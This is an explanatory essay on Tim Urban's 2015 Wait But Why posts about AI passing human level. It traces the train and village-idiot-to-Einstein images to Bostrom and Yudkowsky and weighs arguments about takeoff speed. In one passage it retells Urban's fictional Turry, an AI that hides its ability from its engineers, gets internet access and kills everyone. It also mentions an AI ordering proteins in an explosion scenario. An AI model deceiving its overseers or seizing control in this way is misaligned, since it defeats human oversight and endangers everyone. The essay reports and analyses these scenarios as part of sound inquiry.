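# AI Racing Past Human Level: Tim Urban's Wait But Why Drawings and the "Humanville Station" Train

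## What did Tim Urban say and draw about AI passing human level?

*The AI Revolution* is a two-part essay on artificial intelligence (AI) that the American writer Tim Urban published in January 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why. He writes the blog for general readers in a joking, often profane style and illustrates it with stick figures. Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among its fans. The essay covers nanotechnology, immortality and human extinction, but Urban's central claim is that the moment when machines become as intelligent as people would barely register. AI would look dumb for years, match humans for an instant and then far surpass them.

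Urban published the first part of *The AI Revolution*, "The Road to Superintelligence", on 22 January 2015 and the second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", on 27 January. Gizmodo Australia republished the text of the first part with permission. Urban, who was not an AI researcher, presented the posts as a report on what leading thinkers believed, drawing heavily on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Luke Muehlhauser, then at MIRI, an institute that works on the safety of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015). He generally agreed with the posts and thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. He also listed many corrections, a few of which bear directly on how AI would pass human level.

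### Three grades of AI and a long dull stretch

Urban sorts AI into three grades. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) equals or beats people at only one kind of task. Examples are spam filters, Google Translate and the chess program that can beat the world champion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, can perform any intellectual task that a person can. Urban borrows Bostrom's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and scientific creativity. ASI ranges from a machine slightly smarter than a human to one trillions of times smarter.

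Only narrow AI existed in 2015, and some of it was not as good as the definition requires. Muehlhauser pointed out that computers still lost to people at Go, though he expected that to change soon.

Urban argues that AI would seem unimpressive for a long time and then arrive in a rush, partly because people picture progress as a straight line when it is a curve that steepens. Two drawings at the top of the first post illustrate this. One marks a spot on a graph of progress over time, just before the curve shoots up. The other shows how that spot feels to the person standing on it, who cannot see anything to the right and finds life pretty normal.

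Urban tracks the growth of computer hardware using Kurzweil's measure of how much of a human brain's computing power $1,000 will buy. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs about 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) calculations per second. In 1985, $1,000 bought about a trillionth of that, in 1995 a billionth, in 2005 a millionth, and in 2015 a thousandth. Another thousandfold increase would bring a $1,000 computer level with the brain by 2025. People would barely notice this growth until the last step, because a millionth and a thousandth of a brain both seem negligible.

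The series assumes a thousandfold gain per decade, which means a doubling every year. Urban cites Moore's law in support, but he states it as a doubling about every two years, which would give only about thirtyfold per decade. Muehlhauser added that the brain's computing power is not strictly required, since a good design might need much less and a clumsy one more.

Urban concedes that raw power does not make a machine intelligent and that nobody knew what would. He describes three strategies. Researchers could copy the brain, imitate evolution by breeding the programs that do best at a task, or build a computer whose main job is AI research and let it rewrite itself. He thinks the third may be the most promising.

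### Why AI would not stop at human level

Suppose one of these strategies works, and a machine exists whose intelligence exactly equals a person's. Urban argues that it would still hold large advantages, because of what it is made of:

- **Speed.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a 2015 microprocessor ran at 2 gigahertz, 10 million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at about 120 metres per second, and a computer can send them at the speed of light.
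- **Size and storage.** The skull limits the brain. A computer can grow to any physical size, with a larger working memory and a long-term memory that is both bigger and more exact.
- **Reliability.** Transistors are more accurate than neurons and easier to replace, and a computer can run day and night without tiring.
- **Editing.** Engineers can update software, fix it and experiment on it. They could bring a machine's engineering ability up to the standard of its vision, whereas people are stuck with superb vision and rather poor engineering.
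- **Copying.** A worldwide network of machines running one program could synchronise regularly, so that whatever one of them learned, all of them would know.

Urban says that "human-level" is a milestone only from the human point of view, and that there would be no reason for a machine to stop there as it improves. Together with the machine's advantages, this leads him to his central claim that AI would "only hit human intelligence for a brief instant" before racing on.

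Urban's premise that AI will reach human level by improving itself is shakier than his breezy tone suggests. If he is right, AI will already be improving at an accelerating rate when it gets there. He says that most current models of the process predict this, to which Muehlhauser answered, "They do? Says who?" Muehlhauser thought human engineers would do most of the work until shortly before human level, and self-improvement would take over only beyond it. AI could still pass human level quickly, but how fast it approached that level would depend on how fast people can do research.

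### How intelligence looks, and how Urban says it is

The argument so far covers only why AI would keep going past human level. Urban also claims that this will come as a shock, and he uses two drawings to argue for it.

Urban says people think of animals mainly as far less intelligent than themselves, and see the smartest humans as vastly smarter than the dumbest. His first drawing shows intelligence as people see it, with a wide gap between a dull person and a brilliant one. The second puts the same minds on what Urban calls the grand spectrum of intelligence, where all of humanity fits into a very small range. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had already set two such scales side by side, each with the village idiot and Einstein on it.

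Urban then imagines an AI moving up the scale. For a long time it seems to be getting smarter only by animal standards. When it reaches the bottom of the human range, the "village idiot" (a label he credits to Bostrom), people find it cute, like a dumb human. The climb from there to genius is shorter than they expect. Just after someone declares the machine human-level, it is smarter than Einstein, "and we won't know what hit us".

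The drawings therefore imply that AI will get from the bottom of the human range to the top quickly. This requires both that the range is narrow and that AI is still improving fast when it gets there. Urban uses a different idea to support the second condition.

### Recursive self-improvement and the four-year-old

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. In Urban's example, engineers give a system at the level of the village idiot the goal of raising its own intelligence. Once it reaches, say, Einstein's level, it finds the task easier and makes a bigger leap, which puts it beyond any human and makes the next leap bigger still. The resulting very fast rise is called an intelligence explosion, a term Urban traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. He adds that even an AI that reached human level some other way would by then be smart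 enough to start improving itself.

Urban describes how fast this could go in a scenario he introduces only with "this could happen". After decades of work, a computer understands the world about as well as a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, which no physicist has managed. Ninety minutes later, about two and a half hours after reaching a four-year-old's level, it is a superintelligence 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

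The exact-looking figures convey scale more than they measure anything. Urban remarks that we call people with an IQ of 130 smart but have no word for an IQ of 12,952, and no test exists on which such a score would mean anything. The timetable is a more serious matter. Muehlhauser objected to it, arguing that some learning has to wait for slow events in the physical world. Still, the scenario is important to the essay because it is the only place in the first post where Urban gives a length for "a brief instant."

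### The train

The text of Urban's first post does not mention a train, although many people remember this argument as a train that does not stop at the human station. Urban writes instead that AI zooms, soars and races.

Urban drew the train at the start of his second post. He first recalls the end of the previous post, where he suggested that machines, once they reach human-level intelligence, "might immediately do this". Four drawings follow, with image files named Train1 to Train4. The words "train" and "station" do not appear in the prose around the drawings, and the line about not stopping at Humanville Station is Bostrom's.

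### The staircase

A few paragraphs later, Urban includes another drawing, which he first used in an October 2014 post. It shows a staircase on which each step stands for a level of cognitive ability, with animals on the lower steps and humans above them. He admits in a footnote that he placed the animals by rough guess, not from data.

Urban uses the staircase to distinguish two kinds of superintelligence. A machine might think as humans do, only a million times faster, or its thinking might be better in quality, which Urban considers far more important. Speeding up a chimp's brain thousands of times would not enable it to build a skyscraper, or even to understand that someone had built one, because a chimp sees anything that huge as part of the landscape. A machine just two steps above humans would be only slightly superintelligent by the drawing's standards, but even if it tried to explain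 its thoughts, humans could no more follow them than chimps can follow human thoughts. The gap between humans and a machine near the top of the staircase would be more like the gap between ants and humans.

The paired drawings show the human range as small, and the staircase removes it entirely by putting the village idiot and Einstein on the same step. Urban says a machine might need years to get from the chimp's step to the next one up. Two steps above humans, it might need only hours per step, and ten steps above them, it might climb four steps every second. A second version of the staircase shows humanity's position shortly after the news of the first human-level machine. Urban gives no figure for the human step, though it matters most to his claim. The time falls somewhere between years and hours, which is a wide interval.

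### What the experts said, and Urban's own estimate

The second post is more careful about timing than the first. Urban describes Bostrom's three speeds of "takeoff", the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was the most likely, but Urban says the question is still open.

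Urban illustrates the danger with a story in which an AI passes human level quickly. Turry, a machine that a small company built to write marketing notes by hand, asks for a larger stock of casual English to learn from. The engineers decide to connect it to the internet for an hour because they believe it is far below human level. It has already surpassed them and foreseen their decision, and a month later it kills everyone. The engineers miss the crossing because Turry hides its ability, not because the human range is narrow.

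Urban also reports a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when they expected human-level AI and how soon superintelligence would follow. The median respondent thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2040, and gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. From those two probabilities, Urban guessed that the median respondent would have put the chance at 50% for a gap of about twenty years, so he estimated that superintelligence would arrive in 2060.

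Muehlhauser thought the 2040 figure was a little early because it pools several surveys, and many of the respondents were not AI scientists. The median among the most-cited living AI scientists was 2050. Urban had also written in his first post that many thinkers in the field expected the step to superintelligence to be very quick. Muehlhauser wrote that this was true, but that these thinkers were in the minority, as Urban acknowledged in his second post.

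The essay never quite reconciles the twenty years with the two and a half hours. The two figures can be brought closer, because the survey was about the distance from human level to superintelligence, while the paired drawings are about the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. An AI could go from village idiot to Einstein in a few months and still need two decades to reach superintelligence. But the four-year-old scenario covers both distances in two and a half hours, and in the survey Urban relied on, the typical expert gave even a two-year version of it a one in ten chance.

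## Where did the train and the scale from village idiot to Einstein come from, and how did they spread?

The scale comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, who was showing it to audiences by 2006. The train comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which also contains the scale. The two images originally illustrated different points. Urban used both in January 2015, and Bostrom combined them in a single passage of a talk later that year.

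### Yudkowsky's three diagrams

Yudkowsky often drew a "scale of intelligence" when he lectured on the intelligence explosion. His May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* gives three versions of it, each a horizontal line. The first runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He calls this view parochial because it comes from dealing socially only with other humans. The second has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right.

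He puts Einstein next to the village idiot because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most a few minor genetic "engine tweaks". The distance between them "in the space of brain designs" is therefore tiny, and much smaller than the distance from the village idiot to a chimp. He adds that a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

The third diagram shows what Yudkowsky thinks people get wrong. He credits Carl Shulman with noticing that some academics who wrote about human enhancement seemed to have a different line in mind. It runs in even steps from mouse to chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman (a technologically enhanced person) and finally Einstein, who ranks above even the enhanced human.

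Yudkowsky heard a similar view at the 2006 Singularity Summit, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at his diagram and told him, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, partly because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a "cultural gap". At twelve he had read about Jupiter Brains, imaginary computers as big as a planet, and he reserved the right-hand side of the scale for such things. He admits that arguing from science fiction is a logical fallacy, but he thinks the genre helped him imagine minds outside the human range.

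Yudkowsky does not report any reason that Hofstadter gave. Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, suggested several. One argued that Einstein could solve many times more problems than the village idiot, who probably belonged nearer the chimp. Another thought the two men shared the abilities people pick up without effort, such as speaking a native language, and differed far more in deliberate reasoning. A third asked what units the scale used.

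Anna Salamon commented that the line could measure either how much effort it takes to design a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. The gap between chimps and humans is obviously far larger than any gap among humans on the first measure, but this is less clear on the second. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as his readers believed. He wanted to plot the mental ability behind accomplishments, which also depend on circumstances. If someone locked one of two identical Einsteins in an asylum, that one would achieve less with the same brain. And if a virus killed enough clever people to lower the whole population's intelligence, people who might otherwise have managed a McDonald's would become the next generation's physicists.

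Yudkowsky wrote the essay to explain why his ideal of intelligence had never been Einstein, but an AI that did not yet exist. His forecast about AI passing through the human range is not in the essay but in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a collection that Bostrom co-edited. The draft carries a 2007 copyright date. Yudkowsky wrote there that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" purely because people take the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale. The Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes this sentence and notes that Bostrom's book cites Yudkowsky on the point.

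In this version the jump is only apparent, and even a machine improving at a steady rate would seem to make it. Urban's version is more dramatic because the machine also speeds up.

### Bostrom's train

The train appears early in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, after Bostrom discusses why forecasters so often place human-level machines about twenty years in the future. He writes that human-level AI is not the final destination, however many stops come before it, and that superhuman AI is only a short distance farther along the tracks. He adds that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and is likely to "swoosh right by".

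Bostrom then quotes I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and complains that most AI pioneers never considered what would come after human level, even though they believed it was near. He jokes that imagining a machine as clever as a person had exhausted their "speculation muscle". The train is a reply to people who treat human level as the end point of AI progress. The image doesn't depend on the village idiot being close to Einstein in intelligence, because a fast enough train can pass quickly through even a long station.

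The scale appears some sixty pages later. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) says that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Brundage takes this to illustrate how large a machine's advantages over biological brains could be. Yudkowsky's anatomical argument had relied on the gap between chimps and people, whereas the comparison Brundage describes relies on a gap above humans that nobody has observed.

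Bostrom used the two images together in a TED talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He first describes the scale as most people picture it, with the village idiot at one end and "Ed Witten, or Albert Einstein, or whoever your favorite guru is" at the other. (Witten is a physicist known for his work on string theory.) Bostrom then gives what he thinks is probably the true picture for AI. It starts at zero, and after many years of hard work it may reach the level of a mouse, able to find its way through a cluttered space. Many more years and a lot of investment may bring it to the level of a chimpanzee, and still more years to that of the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," he says, and he introduces the train in the next sentence.

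Yudkowsky's essay compares existing brains, whereas Bostrom's talk predicts how long AI research will take to cover each stretch of the line. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates this extra step from the original claim. Some people who argue that the village idiot is close to Einstein also infer that getting an AI from one to the other will take little effort.

Another part of the talk shows why the step from a short distance between brains to a short time for AI needs its own defence. A few minutes earlier, Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape that had learned 200 symbols. He says their brains are "basically the same thing", because the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor left no time for complicated differences to evolve. If the step held, AI should get from chimpanzee to human level quickly as well, yet Bostrom describes researchers working harder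 on that stretch than on any other.

The wording also became firmer. In the book the train "might not pause", while in the talk it "doesn't stop", although Bostrom follows this with the same "likely" as in the book. People usually remember the version from the talk.

### What Urban borrowed and what he added

Urban published his two posts after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and before Bostrom's TED talk, so he cannot have taken the images from the talk. The book is the most likely source. It comes first in the reading list at the end of the second post on Wait But Why (2015), where Urban calls it the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers of AI. He had also watched at least one of Bostrom's earlier lectures. In a footnote, he describes Kurzweil interrupting Bostrom from the audience and getting an annoyed look in return.

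Urban credits Bostrom with the label "village idiot", which is accurate but incomplete because it leaves out Yudkowsky. He knew Yudkowsky's work and quotes both Yudkowsky and Hofstadter in the second post, though on other subjects. He names no source for the train in the text around the drawings.

Urban's main addition is the onlookers, who have feelings and find the machine cute. Yudkowsky's chapter had only implied an onlooker, since a jump can be "apparently" sharp only to someone watching. His essay had also used the word "cute", but there a superintelligent machine from science fiction looks at Einstein's intelligence and thinks it "very cute of him".

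### How the images spread

Urban's first post had about 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out five days later. The following week, Kottke (2015) shared the series on his blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. He quoted the passage in which an AI rises from village idiot to Einstein, along with the story of the four-year-old.

Gizmodo Australia republished the first post, and organisations concerned with AI risk recommended the series. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson" in a notice headed *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015).

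Y Combinator (2018) introduced a podcast interview with Urban by saying that his posts about AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox had "been read millions of times". The AI series may account for only part of that figure. Urban also presented his ideas about AI in person, including in a talk at Wharton that Knowledge at Wharton reported on.

Some people read the argument without Urban's drawings. An admirer announced a shortened version on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products. It takes 33 minutes to read, compared with about an hour and a half for the 23,532-word original. The admirer said they loved Urban's style, but they simplified the English, changed some of the examples and replaced the pictures.

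BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made an audio version of Urban's first post for its series of course readings and offered it among the resources for its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. Listeners hear the argument about the village idiot but cannot see the two scales that go with it. The recording does not cover the train, which Urban drew in the second post.

The train also reached the public separately, through Bostrom's talk. On the day the talk went online, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a notice that quoted the whole passage about the scale and the station. Bostrom was an adviser to the centre, so this was partly colleagues promoting his work.

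*Superintelligence FAQ*, a set of questions and answers on the forum LessWrong, adds numbers to the scale. It gives Einstein a score of 100, an average person 98, the village idiot 90, chimps 60, rats 30 and flatworms 10. It justifies these scores by evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps and about five million to get from chimps to humans. Getting from an average person to Einstein took only random variation.

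However, the numbers do not follow from those dates. The gap between rats and chimps is 30 points, the same as the gap between chimps and the village idiot, although the first took evolution ten times as long. The numbers illustrate the idea that humans are close together, but they are not the units that a reader had asked Yudkowsky for.

### Credit for the train in 2026

People were still retelling Urban's series a decade later. *The Path to Superintelligent AI*, a blog post from March 2025, goes through his three grades of AI and says that few thinkers have explored the subject as clearly. The underlying picture of intelligence as a single line is also still common. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an academic paper that argues against this picture, begins by observing that discussions of AI progress often rank all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent.

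At least one account treats the train as Urban's. In May 2026, a company called Ray Data Co wrote notes on his first post that list the "train station" metaphor among its key ideas. The company describes human-level AI as a station that the system passes through, where the important question is how long it stays. This summarizes the metaphor fairly, but the station is Bostrom's, and Urban's drawings of the train are in his second post. The company also uses "staircase" for the three grades of AI, although the steps in Urban's staircase drawing represent animals and humans.

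One company's notes cannot show how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make because Urban did draw a train and did not say in the text beside it where the idea came from. In the same notes, the company advises citing the essay "for framework, never for fact."

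## Does it follow that AI would match humans only briefly?

Urban's conclusion rests on four claims. He runs them together, but each could be true or false without the others:

1. Nothing makes AI progress stop at human level.
2. The human range is narrow.
3. AI moves through the human range at least as fast as it moved before.
4. Self-improvement speeds it up.

How much of this a person has to accept depends on which conclusion they want to reach.

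| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI eventually passes the best humans | No stop at human level |
| AI crosses the human range much faster than it got from chimp to village idiot | A narrow range and no slowdown |
| AI crosses the human range in hours | An enormous speed-up |
| Superintelligence comes soon after human-level AI | No stop at human level and a large speed-up |

Yudkowsky's "apparently" sharp jump needs only a narrow range and steady progress, while Urban's story of the four-year-old needs the enormous speed-up.

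### Width over speed

The crossing time T is the width of the human range, W, divided by the speed of progress through it, v:

T = W / v

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimp and the village idiot are 10 units of intelligence apart and that AI took 10 years to cover the distance, or 1 unit a year. At that speed, AI would cross the human range in six months if the range were 0.5 units wide, but in five years if it were 5 units wide.

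Even one person's guesses about the width can differ by more than this. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* puts 30 points between chimps and the village idiot and 10 between the village idiot and Einstein. He later tried out a scale with chimps at 20, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI again needs ten years to get from chimp to village idiot, the FAQ's scores give a crossing time of three years and four months, and the later scores give fifty years. Alexander changed his mind after seeing how slowly computers passed through the human range at games such as chess.

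If the speed changes along the way, the crossing time is the sum of the times AI spends on each small step, which is an integral from the bottom of the human range to the top:

T = ∫ dI / v(I)

Here I is the level of intelligence and v(I) is the speed at that level. If AI passes the village idiot at 1 unit a year and gains another 1 unit a year of speed for every unit it climbs, it crosses a range of W units in ln(1 + W) years. The 5-unit range then takes about 1.8 years instead of five, and the 0.5-unit range takes about five months instead of six. This acceleration shortens the crossing a lot if the range is wide, but AI crosses a narrow range before it has sped up much.

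None of this gets close to Urban's two and a half hours. To cross even the 0.5-unit range in that time, AI would have to move about 1,750 times faster than it did between chimp and village idiot.

Stretching the scale increases the width of the human range and AI's measured speed by the same factor, so the crossing time stays the same. Drawing humans close together therefore proves nothing about the crossing time unless AI progresses at a steady speed on the scale in the drawing, and nobody has shown that it does on Yudkowsky's scale.

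Which gap is larger can depend on the scale. Alexander looks at the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimps is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimps and humans is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). A commenter on Overcoming Bias suspected that some of the disagreement about Einstein's position came from some people using a logarithmic scale and others a linear one without realising it.

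### Is there a stop at human level?

The first claim is the safest of the four, and some of Bostrom's critics accept it. In his talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) attacks most of Bostrom's case but grants that no physical law caps intelligence at human level. He says a cheetah might once have looked like the fastest thing possible, but a motorcycle is faster. Evolution couldn't produce a motorcycle directly and had to produce people first. Cegłowski thinks intelligence probably has some natural limit, but it could be twice the human level or sixty thousand times.

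The physical advantages on Urban's list, such as a computer's freedom to grow, are a reason to expect some room above human level. But size alone isn't enough. A sperm whale's brain is five times as big as a human's, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) asks what evidence anyone has that humans aren't already at or just below the maximum possible intelligence. It is a fair question, but he has no evidence that the limit is at the human level either. A limit would also matter only once AI got close to it. Einstein existed, so a mind at the top of the human range is possible, and AI could cross that range in a week and then get stuck slightly above it.

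### How far apart are people?

Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow because Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same brain. But similar designs can perform very differently, as when one of two cars of the same model won't start.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whom Alexander quotes, makes a similar point about genes. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so people will differ in ability no matter how hard it is to improve a brain. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. If Grace is right, the small genetic difference between the village idiot and Einstein shows how easily a brain goes wrong, but is a poor guide to how much work AI researchers will need to get from one to the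 other.

Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considered whether people are bad at chess because they can't use most of their brain for it. He imagined a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. Similarly, brains solve hard equations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. On this theory, good chess players have found a way to use more of their brains for chess.

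The theory works less well for driving, which uses abilities built into the brain. In 2017, Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

He came to take seriously the idea that the range of human intelligence is enormous. Most of the variation in animal size is among whales, because greater size was useful where they live and their body plan could grow. Humans might similarly account for most of the variation in intelligence. As a very weak check, he compared brain volumes. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, while chimp brains range from 275 to 500. The spread among the men is similar to, though a bit smaller than, the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimp's. Volume probably understates how much people differ, because a brain can work badly without being small.

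Evidence that the human range is wide might also be a reason to expect AI to cross it faster. Evolution produced humans quickly, so if they are vastly more intelligent than chimps, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. He noted that AI progress up to 2017 didn't fit this pattern, since every better chess program had taken a lot of work.

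### Is there a line at all?

Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a line, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He says nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Machines likewise beat people at some kinds of thinking and do worse at others, and Kelly expects this to continue because no design can be best at everything. He points out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task.

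Cegłowski makes the related complaint that people treat intelligence like the speed of a computer chip when nobody can define it except by pointing to humans. MIRI responded to a similar objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, saying that Bostrom cares about intelligence as the power to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that any other kinds matter less for safety. I think this makes "smarter than humans" a useful phrase, since a machine could qualify by being better than people at enough important things.

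AI could cross the range of human ability quickly at every task and still take decades to surpass people at all of them, because the crossings needn't happen together. Suppose each crossing takes six months, but AI starts with arithmetic and finishes with plumbing about fifty years later. In between, it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

IQ can't supply the missing line either, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. The average score is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above average. On this definition, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. The IQ of 12,952 that Urban mentions would be about 857 standard deviations above average, where there is no population to rank anyone against.

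Urban's description of a machine as "170,000 times more intelligent" than a human requires a scale with a true zero, as height has. IQ has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. IQ tests also rely on the fact that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in someone who picked up the words from context, but it is a much weaker sign in a machine that has read most of the internet.

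### What sets the speed

Bostrom has his own formula for the speed. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power, the effort going into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

The crossing time is then the integral of R/O across the human range. AI crosses quickly if effort is high or improvement is easy.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom expects the effort put into improving AI to grow once it reaches human level, first because success attracts money and then because the AI contributes to the work. He uses "crossover" for the point where the AI does most of the improving. He also expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, to fall, and concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

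Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives from the formula that intelligence grows exponentially if the AI's contribution to the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear. In the worked example, the speed of 1 + x, where x is the number of units above the village idiot, could come from an effort of 1 + x and a recalcitrance of 1. If recalcitrance also rises to 1 + x, the speed is back to 1 unit a year and the 5-unit range takes five years again, even though the AI is improving itself the whole time.

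Recalcitrance could rise because researchers, or an AI, find the easy improvements first. In his second Wait But Why post, Urban has doubters argue that each advance gets exponentially harder, which cancels out the exponential growth, but he takes the argument no further than "And so on." Kurzweil, whose curves Urban relies on, similarly told Kelly that adding each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate.

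Benthall goes further and argues that an AI could hardly improve its own ability to predict, because accuracy can't be better than perfect and its hardware has a maximum speed. These are real limits, but he doesn't show that they are anywhere near human level. His better point is that an AI can't get new data just by thinking, so how fast it improves depends partly on the world around it.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the whole matter as an open question about returns. If an AI invests some thinking in improving itself, how much extra thinking does it get back? He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. What mattered there was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. He describes three cases for AI:

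- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain costs exponentially more computing, and self-improvement peters out.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** One AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, and quickly leaves everyone behind.

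Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion is that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns how hard it was for evolution to improve intelligence, which may differ from how hard it is for engineers.

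The reactor also shows why delay matters. Its k was 1.0006, but its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without those late neutrons, the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, good returns on AI self-improvement would cause a sudden explosion only if they also came quickly, and waiting for a new chip factory or a long training run would slow them down.

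*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far a useful tool can be from the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their time at work searching, so they save 0.05% of their total working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google's products would have to do most of its employees' work before this feedback became noticeable.

The same problem affects the bottom of the human range. Urban starts his self-improving AI at the level of the village idiot, but an AI at that level couldn't do AI research. If AI climbs a five-unit human range at one unit a year and becomes useful to researchers only after four units, it has already spent four years in the range, and self-improvement can shorten only the fifth. Self-improvement would then speed up the climb from Einstein to superintelligence far more than the climb from the village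 idiot to Einstein. An AI with uneven abilities is the exception, because it could be excellent at programming while still hopeless at other things.

### Waiting for the world

Muehlhauser objects that learning often has to wait for slow events, which sets a minimum crossing time. He counts even a one-second test as slow. If the five-year crossing includes one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks a million times faster still needs at least a year.

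Kelly calls the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on cells take time however clever the biologist is, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they are faster than reality only because they leave things out. Urban's AI, with a four-year-old's understanding, could perhaps write down its grand theory of physics in an hour, but it couldn't find out whether the theory was true. Even Yudkowsky's explosion scenario has the AI ordering custom proteins from laboratories, some of which advertise a seventy-two-hour turnaround. That is nearly thirty times as long as Urban allows for his AI to become superintelligent.

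AI research has a lower floor than biology because its experiments mostly run on computers. The floor isn't zero, since training a large model takes time and computing power.

### Would human-made text slow AI down?

Cegłowski observed in 2016 that AI was succeeding through training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not through rewriting itself. He saw nothing inside such a network for the AI to tweak, short of retraining on more data. Companies later built large language models by training networks to predict text, most of it written by people. This suggests that progress could slow down in the human range in particular, because a system that learns by imitating people may get as good as they are and then run out of examples.

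Bostrom had expected human writing to have the opposite effect, because a human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much better. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why the AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Language models did read it first, so AI had gained much of this benefit before reaching human level.

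An AI that learns by copying people could still surpass them. A single model can learn from specialists in every field, which no person can do. Predicting what a chemist will report after an experiment can also be harder than writing the report, because the chemist has seen the result.

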